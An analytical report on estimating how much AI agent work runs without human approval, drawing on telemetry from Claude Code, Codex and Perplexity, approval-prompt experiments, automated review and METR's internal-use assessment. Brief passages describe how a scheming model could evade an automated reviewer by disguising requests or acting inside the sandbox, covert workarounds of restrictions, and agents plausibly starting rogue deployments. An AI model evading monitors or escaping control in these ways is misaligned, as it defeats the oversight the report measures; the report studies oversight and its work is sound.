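| All, counted by call | | | 30,000 | 27% |
| All, counted by session | 1,000 | | | 15% |

The share of calls matches the study's overall result, but the share of sessions is just over half as large. Complex sessions make up a tenth of all sessions but account for 70% of calls.

The error could also go the other way, because some unsupervised agents have very short sessions. An agent that checks a server every five minutes, using two tool calls each time, starts 288 sessions a day but makes only 576 calls, fewer than three of the complex sessions in the table make. If customers run many agents like this, counting sessions instead of calls would raise the share with no human involved. So the study's 27% is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the share of sessions with no human involved.

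A developer that knew the length of each session could easily correct for the overrepresentation of long sessions in a sample of calls. A session with 210 calls is 21 times as likely to contribute a given sampled call as a session with 10, so the developer would give each call from the longer session 1/21 of the weight. Customers could make this possible by attaching a random session number to their requests, which would reveal nothing about the content. However, they would have to do this consistently, and the customers willing to might not be typical.

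Agents that run on the developer's own servers are another source of session data. Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Platform describes a hosted agent service in which the customer creates a session and sets a permission policy for each group of tools. A policy can allow every call, require a person to approve every call, or have the server evaluate each call and then run, refuse or pause it. By default, the standard agent tools run without asking, while tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to outside services, require approval. The developer can therefore count sessions by policy instead of using a model to infer permissions from the text. But these results may not hold for the rest of the API, because companies that build a custom harness may do so to set different permissions.

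### Correcting for classifier error

The sample is large enough that random sampling error is negligible, about 0.1 percentage points for the share of calls with no human involved. Mistakes by the classifier are a much bigger concern. Anthropic checked Claude's answers by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no human was involved, but sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People's words can appear in a record even when nobody is directing the agent, for example when an agent moderates an online forum and reads the messages people post there.

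The observed 27% is therefore probably too low. The standard correction, which epidemiologists also use to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, needs two error rates. Let T be the true share of calls with no human involved. Let D be the detection rate, the fraction of those calls that the classifier correctly identifies. Let F be the false-alarm rate, the fraction of calls with a human involved that the classifier wrongly labels as having none. The observed share is the sum of the correct labels and the false alarms:

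observed share = D × T + F × (1 − T)

Solving for T gives

T = (observed share − F) / (D − F)

If there are no false alarms, this reduces to the observed share divided by the detection rate. Anthropic's post describes the missed cases without giving numbers, so the detection rates below are assumptions.

| Assumed detection rate | Calculation | Implied share with no human involved |
|---|---|---|
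| 100% | 0.27 / 1 | 27% |
| 90% | 0.27 / 0.9 | 30% |
| 80% | 0.27 / 0.8 | 34% |
| 60% | 0.27 / 0.6 | 45% |

The assumption of no false alarms matters much less here. If 2% of the "no human" labels were wrong, the estimate that assumes 80% detection would fall from 34% to 33%.

The difference between simple and complex tasks remains after correction. If Claude detects 80% of unsupervised calls, the corrected shares with no human involved are 16% for simple tasks and 41% for complex ones. The detection rate might differ between the two groups, but even if Claude detected every unsupervised call on complex tasks, it would have to miss about 61% of those on simple tasks for the true shares to be equal. That seems unlikely for short records, which are usually easier to classify.

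A small manual check could replace the assumed detection rate. The missed cases are all among the 73% of calls that Claude labeled as having a human involved. If reviewers read a random sample of 100 of these calls and found that 10 had no human, that would imply that about 7% of all calls were missed cases. The corrected total would then be 34%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 40%, which is narrower than the range in the table.

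Anthropic cannot inspect customers' data by hand, so it validated its classifications on internal data where possible. A detection rate from internal data would apply to customers only if Claude classifies their agents equally well. This may not hold, because employees at an AI company probably run more coding agents and fewer agents that moderate forums than customers do.

It is also important to check both for labels applied wrongly and for cases the labels miss. In a later study of its coding agent, Anthropic compared Claude's labels with data the product recorded automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that Claude had labeled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This is good evidence that the label is usually right when Claude applies it, but a detection rate would require measuring what share of all sessions with code changes received the label.

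False alarms distort estimates more when what is being measured is rare, as irreversible actions are. If 60% of irreversible actions were detected and there were no false alarms, the observed 0.8% would imply a true share of 1.3%. If 80% were detected but only 0.5% of other actions were falsely flagged, it would imply about 0.4%.

Anthropic's post is inconsistent about which figure is an upper bound on human oversight. In the main text, Anthropic estimates that 80% of calls come from agents with at least one safeguard and that 73% have a human in the loop. In a footnote to that sentence, it says that Claude often overestimated human involvement and concludes that 80% is an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight. But in another footnote, attached to the figures for simple and complex tasks, it treats the estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. By that reasoning, the bound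 should be 73%. The 80% figure would still be a valid bound, though looser than necessary, but it is not an estimate of the share of calls a human oversees.

### Test runs and hidden reviews

The 73% is an upper bound only on human involvement visible in the record. A company might have an agent write hundreds of letters overnight and have an employee read them all before sending them. Every call would seem unsupervised to the developer. If the true share of calls with no visible human is 34%, and people later review the output of a quarter of those calls, about 25% of calls have no review, slightly less than the uncorrected 27%. The classifier's errors and the hidden reviews push the estimate in opposite directions, and the study doesn't measure the size of either effect.

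A classifier that reads only the text could also undercount or overcount safeguards. It could miss restrictions that a company places on an agent's access without mentioning them in the agent's instructions. It could also count an instruction to ask before deleting anything as a safeguard, even if the harness does nothing to enforce it.

Claude's classifications do not separate real work from evaluations, in which someone deliberately gives an agent dangerous opportunities. Evaluations are probably most common among the calls with the highest scores, so they distort the figures for rare contexts far more than the overall averages. If 1,000 calls scored high for both risk and autonomy and 700 of them came from tests, the sample would overstate real use of that kind more than threefold.

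Removing everything that looks like a test would cause a different error. Good evaluations imitate real work, so the filter would miss some of them, and it could remove real attacks in which the attacker told the model that a break-in was an authorized exercise. Tests can also have real effects. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes evaluation runs in which Claude acted on real websites. A developer would do better to ask customers to mark their evaluation traffic, then report marked and unmarked calls separately.

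Visible human involvement does not guarantee that a person makes the important decisions, either. In a randomized trial reported in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with a coding agent. For choices with more than one reasonable answer, the researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. Anyone reading a log of such a session would see a qualified human in the loop throughout, but "a human in the loop in some way" is a much weaker condition than timely human review. The trial concerned matters of judgment, though, so the analysts might have been quicker to object to an obviously harmful action.

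Some of the missing information is in the customer's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes scoring an agent's autonomy without running the agent, by inspecting its orchestration code (the software that runs it). For the online shop, an inspector could find the line that sends large refunds to a manager, even if no refund in the sample was large enough to trigger it. The model's developer does not normally have this code, so customers would have to share it or do the scoring themselves. An inspector also could not tell from the code how often a company uses each agent, or whether the manager reads the refund requests before approving them.

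## Telemetry from coding and computer-use agents

A developer can measure supervision and link requests into sessions much more easily when it makes the agent itself. For example, the coding agents Claude Code and Codex produce telemetry, which is data that a product records automatically, such as how long the agent ran and which settings the user chose.

### What an agent product records

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code lists the events a company can collect about its staff's use of the tool. Every session and prompt has an identifier, so an analyst can trace each tool call to the prompt that led to it. The tool measures the user's active time at the keyboard separately from the time the agent spends working. It also labels requests from subagents, the helpers an agent starts to do part of a job. By default, the exported data leave out the text of prompts.

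The permission decision is the most useful record for counting contexts. When the agent requests a tool, the log shows whether the request was approved or denied, and whether the decision came from a settings file, an automatic script or the user. Anthropic keeps the same record for its desktop agent, Cowork, and OpenAI's Codex logs include approval decisions and blocked network connections. An analyst can therefore distinguish actions that a user approved at the time from those that an existing rule allowed.

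Telemetry cannot show whether the user read a command before approving it. It also may not show everything an agent has access to, since an agent that can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) may be able to use any password or key on the machine. Claude Code sometimes starts a turn on its own and logs it with the same event as a person's prompt, so counting these events overstates how often people took part.

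### How long Claude Code works between messages

Anthropic's February 2026 study found that the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

These long turns are rare by any measure, but their share depends on whether it is measured in turns, sessions or working time. If sessions average four turns, at most 0.4% of sessions contain one of the longest 0.1% of turns. Assuming the average turn lasts two minutes, those turns take up at least 2% of the agent's working time.

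The rise was smooth and did not jump when new models came out. Anthropic concludes that users were growing more trusting or ambitious, and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But the 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users doubled in about a month. An influx of beginners with short tasks can lower this percentile even if existing users work as before. The percentile is therefore a poor measure of how quickly autonomy is growing, unless the developer also reports it for a fixed group of users.

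A long turn may also be supervised. The turn ends only when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so a programmer who watches the screen for 40 minutes without typing produces the same record as one who leaves the room.

### Automatic approval and interruptions

Claude Code's default at the time was to ask before each action, but users could let it run without manual approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, and those with around 750 did it in over 40%. The share for the whole product depends on how many sessions come from each group. If each group produced half the sessions, the share would be about 30%. It would rise as users gained experience, even if users at each experience level behaved the same as before.

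Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic attributes this to people shifting from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Users' reasons for interrupting only partly support this. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had enough help to continue alone. Interruptions show that someone was present, but most seem to concern the quality or speed of the work, so they are weak evidence that the user would notice a harmful command among hundreds of routine ones. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more correction.

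Claude also stops on its own, and on complex tasks it asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. In about a third of these stops, Claude offers the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% it seeks approval or confirmation before an action. Each stop gives a person a chance to look at the work. However, the agent chooses when to stop, and a model covertly working around a restriction would probably not pause to ask about it. Estimates of misbehavior should therefore give these stops less weight than checks the agent cannot avoid.

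Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Interventions may have fallen partly because there was less to correct.

### Who decides, and on what kind of work

Permission settings do not show how much the agent decides. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines this in about 400,000 interactive sessions from about 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

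A person can thus direct a session closely and still leave nearly every command to the agent. For example, someone may ask for a specific change to a database, and the agent may choose a command that also deletes old records. The person made the plan, but the harm comes from how the agent chose to carry it out. So even when people do most of the planning, the agent can have high autonomy in execution, where many accidents would happen.

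A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around 10 actions on average, occasionally more than 100. Claude took about 16 actions per turn when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, compared with eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. It took about 12 actions per prompt for users who seemed expert in the subject and about five for novices. Experts seem to account for a disproportionate share of the least closely directed work, and their knowledge may make mistakes easier to catch afterward.

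Anthropic also sorted sessions by their main purpose. "Operating software", which means deploying, configuring and monitoring systems or running pipelines, grew from 14% to 21% of sessions over the seven months. Fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. The change is important because a deployment error can affect customers at once, unlike an error in a draft program, which usually does nothing until someone runs it.

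Still, 21% is not the share of sessions with high permissions. The operating software category includes configuring a hobby project on a laptop, and a session in another category may have access to a company's production database. To measure permissions, Anthropic would have to determine what each session could access, for example whether it had credentials for a live system.

### Bypass mode and standing rules

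The most direct figures on permission settings come from a product announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published that August. It reports that:

- 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode
- 49.5% of active command-line users have written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking
- 62% of users have at some time used bypass mode or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands
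- users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see

Two of these figures are shares of users, one is a share of sessions and one is a share of prompts, so they cannot be added or averaged. A person who tried bypass mode once counts toward the 62% as much as one who uses it daily.

A standing rule can be nearly as permissive as bypass mode. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts a general-purpose programming language such as Python. Since a Python program can delete files or send data over the internet, Anthropic considers such rules practically equivalent to allowing everything. It is unclear from the post whether these are shares of all active command-line users or only of those with a rule. The share of all active command-line users who have given the agent almost free use of the shell is 48% under the first reading and about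 24% under the second. The share with a rule was growing by roughly 5 percentage points every five weeks, so the June figure was soon out of date.

The 25% figure is the best available starting point for a count by session. It probably undercounts interactive sessions without step-by-step approval, because it leaves out sessions where a broad rule had the same effect or that switched to bypass mode partway through. It is probably far too high for high-autonomy, high-permission use, because some people choose bypass mode when the agent is working in an isolated environment where it can do little damage, and others watch it work. If bypass mode were equally common in every kind of work, about 5% of interactive sessions would both start in bypass mode and operate software. The true overlap could be anything from zero to 21%.

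### What an approval is worth

The 97% approval rate does not prove that people approve prompts by reflex, as Anthropic argues. If only 1 prompt in 1,000 shows a dangerous command, a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Anthropic contrasts the figure with plans, which users reject 39% of the time, but people reject plans for many reasons, including taste, whereas few have strong preferences about, for example, a command that lists files.

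Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

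The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, and people may be more careful with their employer's systems. Permission prompts caught more in the earlier experiment on overreaching agents, where participants refused about 60% of the actions they should have. The two experiments used different people, products and actions, so the catch rate in real use could lie between these figures or outside them.

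Suppose a developer reports that 70% of its sessions use manual approval. If dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions and always trigger a prompt, then at Anthropic's catch rate, manual approval would stop as many of them as perfect review of about 10% of sessions. At the other experiment's rate, it would stop as many as perfect review of 42% of sessions. A better report would give the share of sessions with manual approval and the measured catch rate separately.

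Many actions never trigger an approval prompt. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative snapshot from OpenAI of 10,000 actions by Codex. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, a restricted area where the agent may read and edit certain files without asking. Under manual approval, the user would have seen the other 720. Even with manual approval, therefore, most actions in a session can go without individual review, though the sandbox limits the damage they can do.

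A model presumably attempts dangerous commands about as often whether or not a tired programmer is there to approve them, so poor review doesn't affect a conditional rate that counts attempts. Estimating how many dangerous commands actually run requires multiplying the number of attempts by the fraction that gets past the reviewer, which was 86.4% in Anthropic's experiment.

### Automated review as the default

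Anthropic reported these figures to justify changing the product. In auto mode, a classifier checks each proposed action and blocks those that seem destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Claude then usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the product returns to manual approval. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans on August 14, 2026, except for users who had chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would soon become the default in most Claude apps on those plans.

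In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers rejected only six that it would have allowed. Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are not a random sample.

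Readers have reason to be cautious about the post's numbers, because Anthropic had decided to replace manual approval and nearly all the numbers it chose to publish make manual approval look poor. The numbers may still be accurate, and the company had little commercial reason to advertise that a quarter of sessions start with no permission checks. But it did not publish figures that would have helped its case less, such as how many bypass sessions run in isolated environments.

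Automated review also makes it misleading to divide sessions simply into supervised and unsupervised. In the example below, the 25% comes from Anthropic and the other numbers are invented.

| Arrangement | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manual approval | 70% | 25% |
| Automated review | 5% | 65% |
| Bypass mode | 25% | 10% |
| Total without human approval | 30% | 75% |
| Total without any review | 25% | 10% |

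The trend depends on which sessions are counted. Sessions without human approval more than doubled, while those without any review fell by more than half. A new default is the main cause of both changes, so neither shows whether users became more or less careful.

Sessions with automated review and broad permissions belong to the high-autonomy, high-permission context because no person reviews the actions in time to stop them. They should be counted separately within it because fewer dangerous commands will run there than in bypass mode. OpenAI's system shows that automated review can replace almost all human approval. Of the 720 actions in the snapshot that left the sandbox, a second agent approved 713 and denied seven, and the user had to respond only three times. Trębacz and colleagues report that sessions in this mode stop for approval about 200 times less often than sessions under manual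 approval.

The reviewer protects against some types of misbehavior better than others. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their system does not defend against a scheming model, which could make a harmful request look harmless or act inside the sandbox, where the reviewer cannot observe it. The 89% block rate for obviously dangerous commands is therefore not an estimate of how often the reviewer would block covert sabotage.

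Automated reviewers can also inflate turn counts. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*, a customer reports that its usage dashboard showed far more turns from the reviewer than from the models its staff had selected. Unless an analyst removes the reviewer's turns, a company that adds more review will seem to use more agents.

### Codex inside and outside OpenAI

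OpenAI has published more about how much work its agent, Codex, does than about what Codex may do without asking. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares people with personal accounts, people with business accounts and OpenAI's own staff. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Fortune (2026) put it at more than 1.6 million in early March.

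| Measure, June 2026 | Personal accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active users of ChatGPT or Codex who used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Codex's share of the text the two products generated | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once in a week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

In the first column, fewer than 1 user in 100 accounts for about a sixth of the output. An average over users can hide this concentration. Among engineers with business accounts, Codex produced 26.8% of the average engineer's output but 88.3% of their combined output, because those who used it generated so much more. A survey of whether people use agents would measure something closer to the average per engineer, but the weighting formula usually requires something closer to the share of combined output.

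Only 60.3% of Codex turns called an external tool, while 21.9% of ChatGPT turns did. Counting all Codex use as agent use and all ChatGPT use as chat would therefore overstate agent use in Codex and miss it in ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT has many more users, its tool-using turns might even outnumber those of Codex, although many are probably simple web searches.

Johnston and colleagues also had a model estimate how long an experienced person would need for each request. They used a 0.1% sample of personal accounts that allowed OpenAI to train on their data. The share of users who made at least one request estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. The share who made at least one request estimated to take an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

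These results are shares of users, which are easy to misread as shares of work. If a user makes 300 requests a month and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an eight-hour task, the chance of at least one is about 26%. So a quarter of users could have made such a request even if only 0.1% of requests were that long. Heavier use would raise the share of users even if the proportion of long requests stayed the same. The task lengths are also estimates of how long a person would take, and an agent may finish an eight-hour task in 20 minutes.

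Running several agents at once limits how closely a user can supervise them, and data on permission settings doesn't capture this limit. During one week in June, 28.6% of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working at once. Outside the company, about two-thirds of users never had more than one agent working at a time, and most of the rest never had more than two.

The median OpenAI employee who used Codex on June 11 had it running for a total of 2.5 hours that day. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents working around the clock, and it had grown by nearly 88% since early April. The median user could in principle watch all 2.5 hours, but a person who watches one agent at a time for eight hours can see at most 11% of the 71 hours as they happen. Someone may review the rest carefully later, but the agent can act before then.

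Runtimes outside OpenAI were much lower, though the 99th percentile grew by about 25% for business users and 50% for personal users. Johnston and colleagues treat the company's staff as a preview of what others may do when cost, training and access are no longer obstacles. This seems reasonable as a guess about the direction of change, but it is a much less reliable forecast of the share of work that will be unsupervised, because a hospital or bank may keep tighter permissions even if agents become cheap and familiar.

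OpenAI's logs contain the approval decisions needed to connect these results to permissions. For example, breaking down runtime by permission mode would show whether the 71-hour users also give their agents full access.

### Perplexity's browser and computer agents

Coding agents work mostly with files and software, but the assistant built into Comet, a web browser from the AI search company Perplexity, can send email, book flights and make purchases. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (2025), a study by Perplexity and academic researchers, covers hundreds of millions of queries from July to October 2025. It counts a query as agentic only if the assistant took control of the browser or acted in an outside application, so searches alone don't count. This definition reflects permissions better than counting every tool use would.

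Personal tasks made up 55% of agentic queries, professional tasks 30% and educational tasks 16%. Help with exercises was the most common task, at 9%. Shopping for goods also made up 9% and account management 7%, but these categories mix harmless steps with consequential ones. Shopping, for example, includes both searching for a product and buying it. The researchers also labeled narrower tasks, including making purchases, sending email and trading stocks, so Perplexity could add up the shares of hard-to-undo tasks. Their classifier agreed with a reference set on 81% of task labels, so it might be too inaccurate for the rarest tasks.

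The study does not report how often anyone approved an action. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an outside review of agent products, found that Comet proceeded on its own once a user had started it, whereas ChatGPT's agent asked for approval before sensitive operations. If Comet made all purchases and sent all messages without asking, the share of tasks involving them would be close to the share of consequential actions without prior approval. But the user might have specified the exact purchase or been watching the browser.

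The study left out business and government customers, people who had opted out of training, and private browsing sessions. It also dropped queries that triggered more than one call to the browser or to an outside application, because the researchers wanted a clear link between a query and its purpose. They describe these queries as rare, but some of the most autonomous queries were probably among them.

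Perplexity's newer agent, Computer, carries out longer jobs. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared it with Perplexity's search product using cases where the same person sent nearly identical first requests to both. Computer worked for an average of 26 minutes per session and Search for 33 seconds.

In a post with the same title, Yang reports that Computer paused for the user at least once in 38% of sessions. It asked for approval in 24.2% and asked an open clarifying question in 16.9%. No approval prompt appeared in 75.8% of sessions, but many of those may have involved only research, with nothing to approve. In 7.9% of sessions, Computer called an outside service through a connector, making an average of 15 such calls per session. To show how common the most concerning sessions are, Perplexity would need to report how many of the 7.9%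 made changes without an approval prompt.

Users stopped Computer in 3.7% of sessions and Search in 3.4%. Yang takes this to mean that people largely trust Computer to finish, but they may instead have gone away to do something else. Per minute of running time, they stopped Computer about 40 times less often than Search, which fits either explanation. All of these comparisons use only requests that people had also tried in a search product, so they probably underrepresent jobs that depend on taking action.

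### When each company measures its own product

Anthropic, OpenAI and Perplexity each chose what to measure about their own agents and which results to publish, so readers cannot tell whether they withheld unflattering ones. Johnston and colleagues are all OpenAI employees or contractors. All three companies benefit if customers believe that agents do a lot of valuable work, and two of them also sell automated review.

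The bias could run in either direction. A company might emphasize its heaviest users because long runtimes are good advertising. It might withhold embarrassing evidence of careless supervision, or publish it to help sell a remedy. A more basic problem is that the companies measured different things. Anthropic published permission settings but few figures on parallel work, OpenAI published the reverse, and Perplexity reported pauses. Even if every figure is accurate, they can't be used to compare the products.

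Customers can provide a partial check, because they can export telemetry from their own staff's sessions. *AI Agent Autonomy*, by Jellyfish Research, uses such exports from clients of Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. The median Claude Code session lasted one minute, and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes. This confirms the general pattern Anthropic found, in which typical use is very short but a small share lasts much longer. The exact lengths are not comparable, because Jellyfish used later data and included time the agent spent waiting. In a small sample, one agent ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated software checks to finish.

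Jellyfish also reports that supervision was low in 83% of the longest turns but only 9% of ordinary ones. Part of this gap comes from its definition, which counts supervision as low when the person is active for 30% of the turn or less. Someone who types for one minute is active for half of a two-minute turn but about 1% of a 90-minute turn, even if they paid the same attention in both. Public collections of coding sessions offer another outside check, though their contributors are volunteers.

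### Runs with no person in the exchange

Nearly all of the Claude Code evidence concerns interactive sessions. The February figures on turn length, approval and interruption and the August figure for bypass mode exclude non-interactive runs, such as those that examine every proposed code change or repair failed tests overnight. The June study of 400,000 sessions also excludes them, although Anthropic says in it that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues exclude non-interactive turns, such as those from batch scripts, from their runtime figures, so the 71 hours a day at OpenAI don't include anything that staff run by script.

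These exclusions made sense for studies of how people work with agents. For estimating unsupervised use, they remove the sessions where supervision may be least. If non-interactive runs make up a fraction n of all sessions, no person approves actions during them, and 25% of interactive sessions also run without approval, then

share of sessions without human approval = 0.25 × (1 − n) + n

| Non-interactive share of sessions (assumed) | Share of all sessions without human approval |
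|---|---|
| 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 32.5% |
| 30% | 47.5% |
| 50% | 62.5% |

Reasonable guesses about the missing number can more than double the total. Many of these runs would still fall outside the high-autonomy, high-permission context because they have narrow permissions or are reviewed later.

Jellyfish's analysis shows why outsiders have trouble filling this gap. The telemetry it receives has no field that records whether a person or a script started the session, and Jellyfish did not try to infer this from other fields, so its longest turns may include both kinds. Anthropic and OpenAI must be able to recognize non-interactive runs, because they removed them. Each could publish the number of such runs, the tool calls they made and the permission modes they used without reading any prompts. Anthropic has called a framework for measuring non-interactive use a priority for future work.

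## Evidence about agents used inside AI companies

Most of the studies described so far cover AI developers' customers. AI companies also run agents on their own code, research and infrastructure. Very little public usage data covers this work, apart from OpenAI's figures on how long its staff run Codex.

### Why internal use needs its own estimate

A company has far fewer employees than customers, so internal use barely affects an average over all its traffic. Suppose 1% of customers' sessions and 20% of internal sessions are high-autonomy and high-permission, and a model misbehaves in 1 in 1,000 of those sessions and never in others. It then misbehaves in 1 in 100,000 customer sessions and 1 in 5,000 internal sessions. If internal sessions are a thousandth of the total, the combined rate is 1.02 in 100,000, and someone who sees only that rate can't tell that the internal rate is 20 times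 the customers' rate.

The stakes can also be higher when AI companies use agents internally. According to *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article that calls for regulation, the most capable models run inside the company first, often months before release, and work on the research and infrastructure used to build their successors. During those months, nearly all of a new model's use is internal, so data on customers' use of an older model are a poor substitute for data on internal use. For similar reasons, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) favors assessing a whole company at regular intervals over assessing one model at its public release.

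### How METR gathered its evidence

The broadest evidence on internal use comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. Each also supplied nonpublic information about what the models could do and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which nonpublic facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which did not require the companies' approval.

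METR mainly wanted to know whether internal agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one but could not make it highly robust. A company's count of its agents would probably miss these, so even a perfect count of authorized use is only a minimum for total use.

The terms of the pilot limit what readers can infer about how often agents worked with high autonomy and broad permissions. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave the pilot without public notice. It could also redact or anonymize nonpublic facts, and METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. A company could have redacted the share of agent sessions without human review, for example, and METR might not have mentioned the redaction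 if its conclusion about rogue deployments did not depend on that figure. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell how much they differ.

The companies' published statements about how much they use AI internally are vague. The newsletter quotes Google as reporting AI assistance in "almost all work that involves writing code", and Anthropic as reporting that AI writes a large percentage of its code. Google's description covers both accepting one suggested line and leaving an agent running overnight. METR also collected 44 incidents of misbehavior, some from its own tests and others from companies' public or private reports. Calculating a rate of misbehavior in internal use would require knowing how many sessions these incidents came from.

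METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026. By early December, it seems to have published only assessments of single companies, some with less access or heavier redaction. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal document. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators had much more access, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they considered most informative. Neither provides a second set of observations comparable to those from the four companies.

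### Permissions and human review

METR's findings on permissions are clearer than its evidence on volume. Scott Meyers, chairman of the law firm Akerman, writes in *A CEO Perspective on METR's Frontier AI Risk Findings* (2026) that METR saw none of the four companies impose strict, universal limits on agents' permissions or require human review. Agents typically had about the same permissions as the person who launched them. One company gave its agents separate login credentials with tailored limits on access.

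These findings don't show what share of agents' work is done with high autonomy and broad permissions. A company that doesn't require human review of everything its agents do might still have people review 95% of it, or 5%. Review can also come too late to stop an agent's actions. Anthropic told METR that its researchers increasingly review and direct agents instead of writing code themselves, but someone who reads a finished code change may not have seen the commands the agent ran to produce it.

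If agents inherit their users' permissions, however, a company could measure those permissions fairly easily. Its access-control system already records which employees can change production systems, read customer data or copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). It would only need to combine these records with the number of agent sessions each employee starts. For example, if 8% of employees can change production systems and they start 20% of agent sessions, about 20% of sessions have that permission. Counting employees instead of sessions would understate the share by more than half. The company with separate credentials could measure the share directly from the agents' own access records.

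### The survey of people who work with agents

Meyers also cites a METR survey of people who use advanced agents. About 40% said they let agents run any command when the work was low-stakes. He does not give the wording of the question or the number of respondents.

The figure probably comes from a survey that METR (2026) ran between February and April 2026. The survey had 349 usable responses and included questions about the permissions people give their agents and how they review the work. METR reported mainly on productivity and left the answers about permissions and review for later analysis.

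If this is the right survey, the 40% is not an estimate for AI companies. The respondents included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. METR recruited them largely through GitHub, academic directories, its own staff and their contacts, and the social network X. METR suggests repeating the survey inside major AI companies.

With 349 answers, random sampling error would be about 5 percentage points either way. Selection bias could cause a much larger error, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. People who enjoy experimenting with agents may have been more willing to complete a long questionnaire about them. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

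Meyers first reports that 40% of users gave agents unrestricted command execution for "low-stakes work", but later omits that qualifier, which makes it sound like a general habit. A low-stakes task can still involve broad permissions, however, since an agent that can run any command may be able to use every password on the machine.

The result is broadly consistent with Anthropic's telemetry, in which between 24% and 48% of active command-line users of Claude Code had given the agent almost free use of the shell. Both the result and the telemetry range are shares of people, not sessions. The agreement makes it more believable that the practice is common among technical users, but it is weak evidence about employees of AI companies working on sensitive systems.

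### OpenAI's monitoring as a census

In March 2026, OpenAI described a much more direct source of evidence, a system in which a language model checks the records of the company's internal coding agents, including their tool calls and reasoning, for signs of misbehavior. IT Brief UK reports that the system monitored tens of millions of trajectories (records of what an agent did during a piece of work) over five months. OpenAI said the system missed less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly from custom or local setups.

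If that figure is right, the system covers nearly all internal coding agents, so its counts would have little sampling error. OpenAI also would not need aggregation thresholds to count rare contexts for its own use. The same model could classify every trajectory by fixed criteria, such as whether a person approved the last consequential action or whether the agent had credentials for a production system, though some classifications would be wrong.

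The published results give the number of alerts but not the share of trajectories from each context. IT Brief UK reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate internal tests, and none at the highest severity level. If there were 20 million trajectories, the overall alert rate was about 1 in 20,000. But if all the alerts came from a context that made up 1% of trajectories, the rate within that context was about 1 in 200. Outsiders can't tell whether alerts were this concentrated unless OpenAI publishes the context shares.

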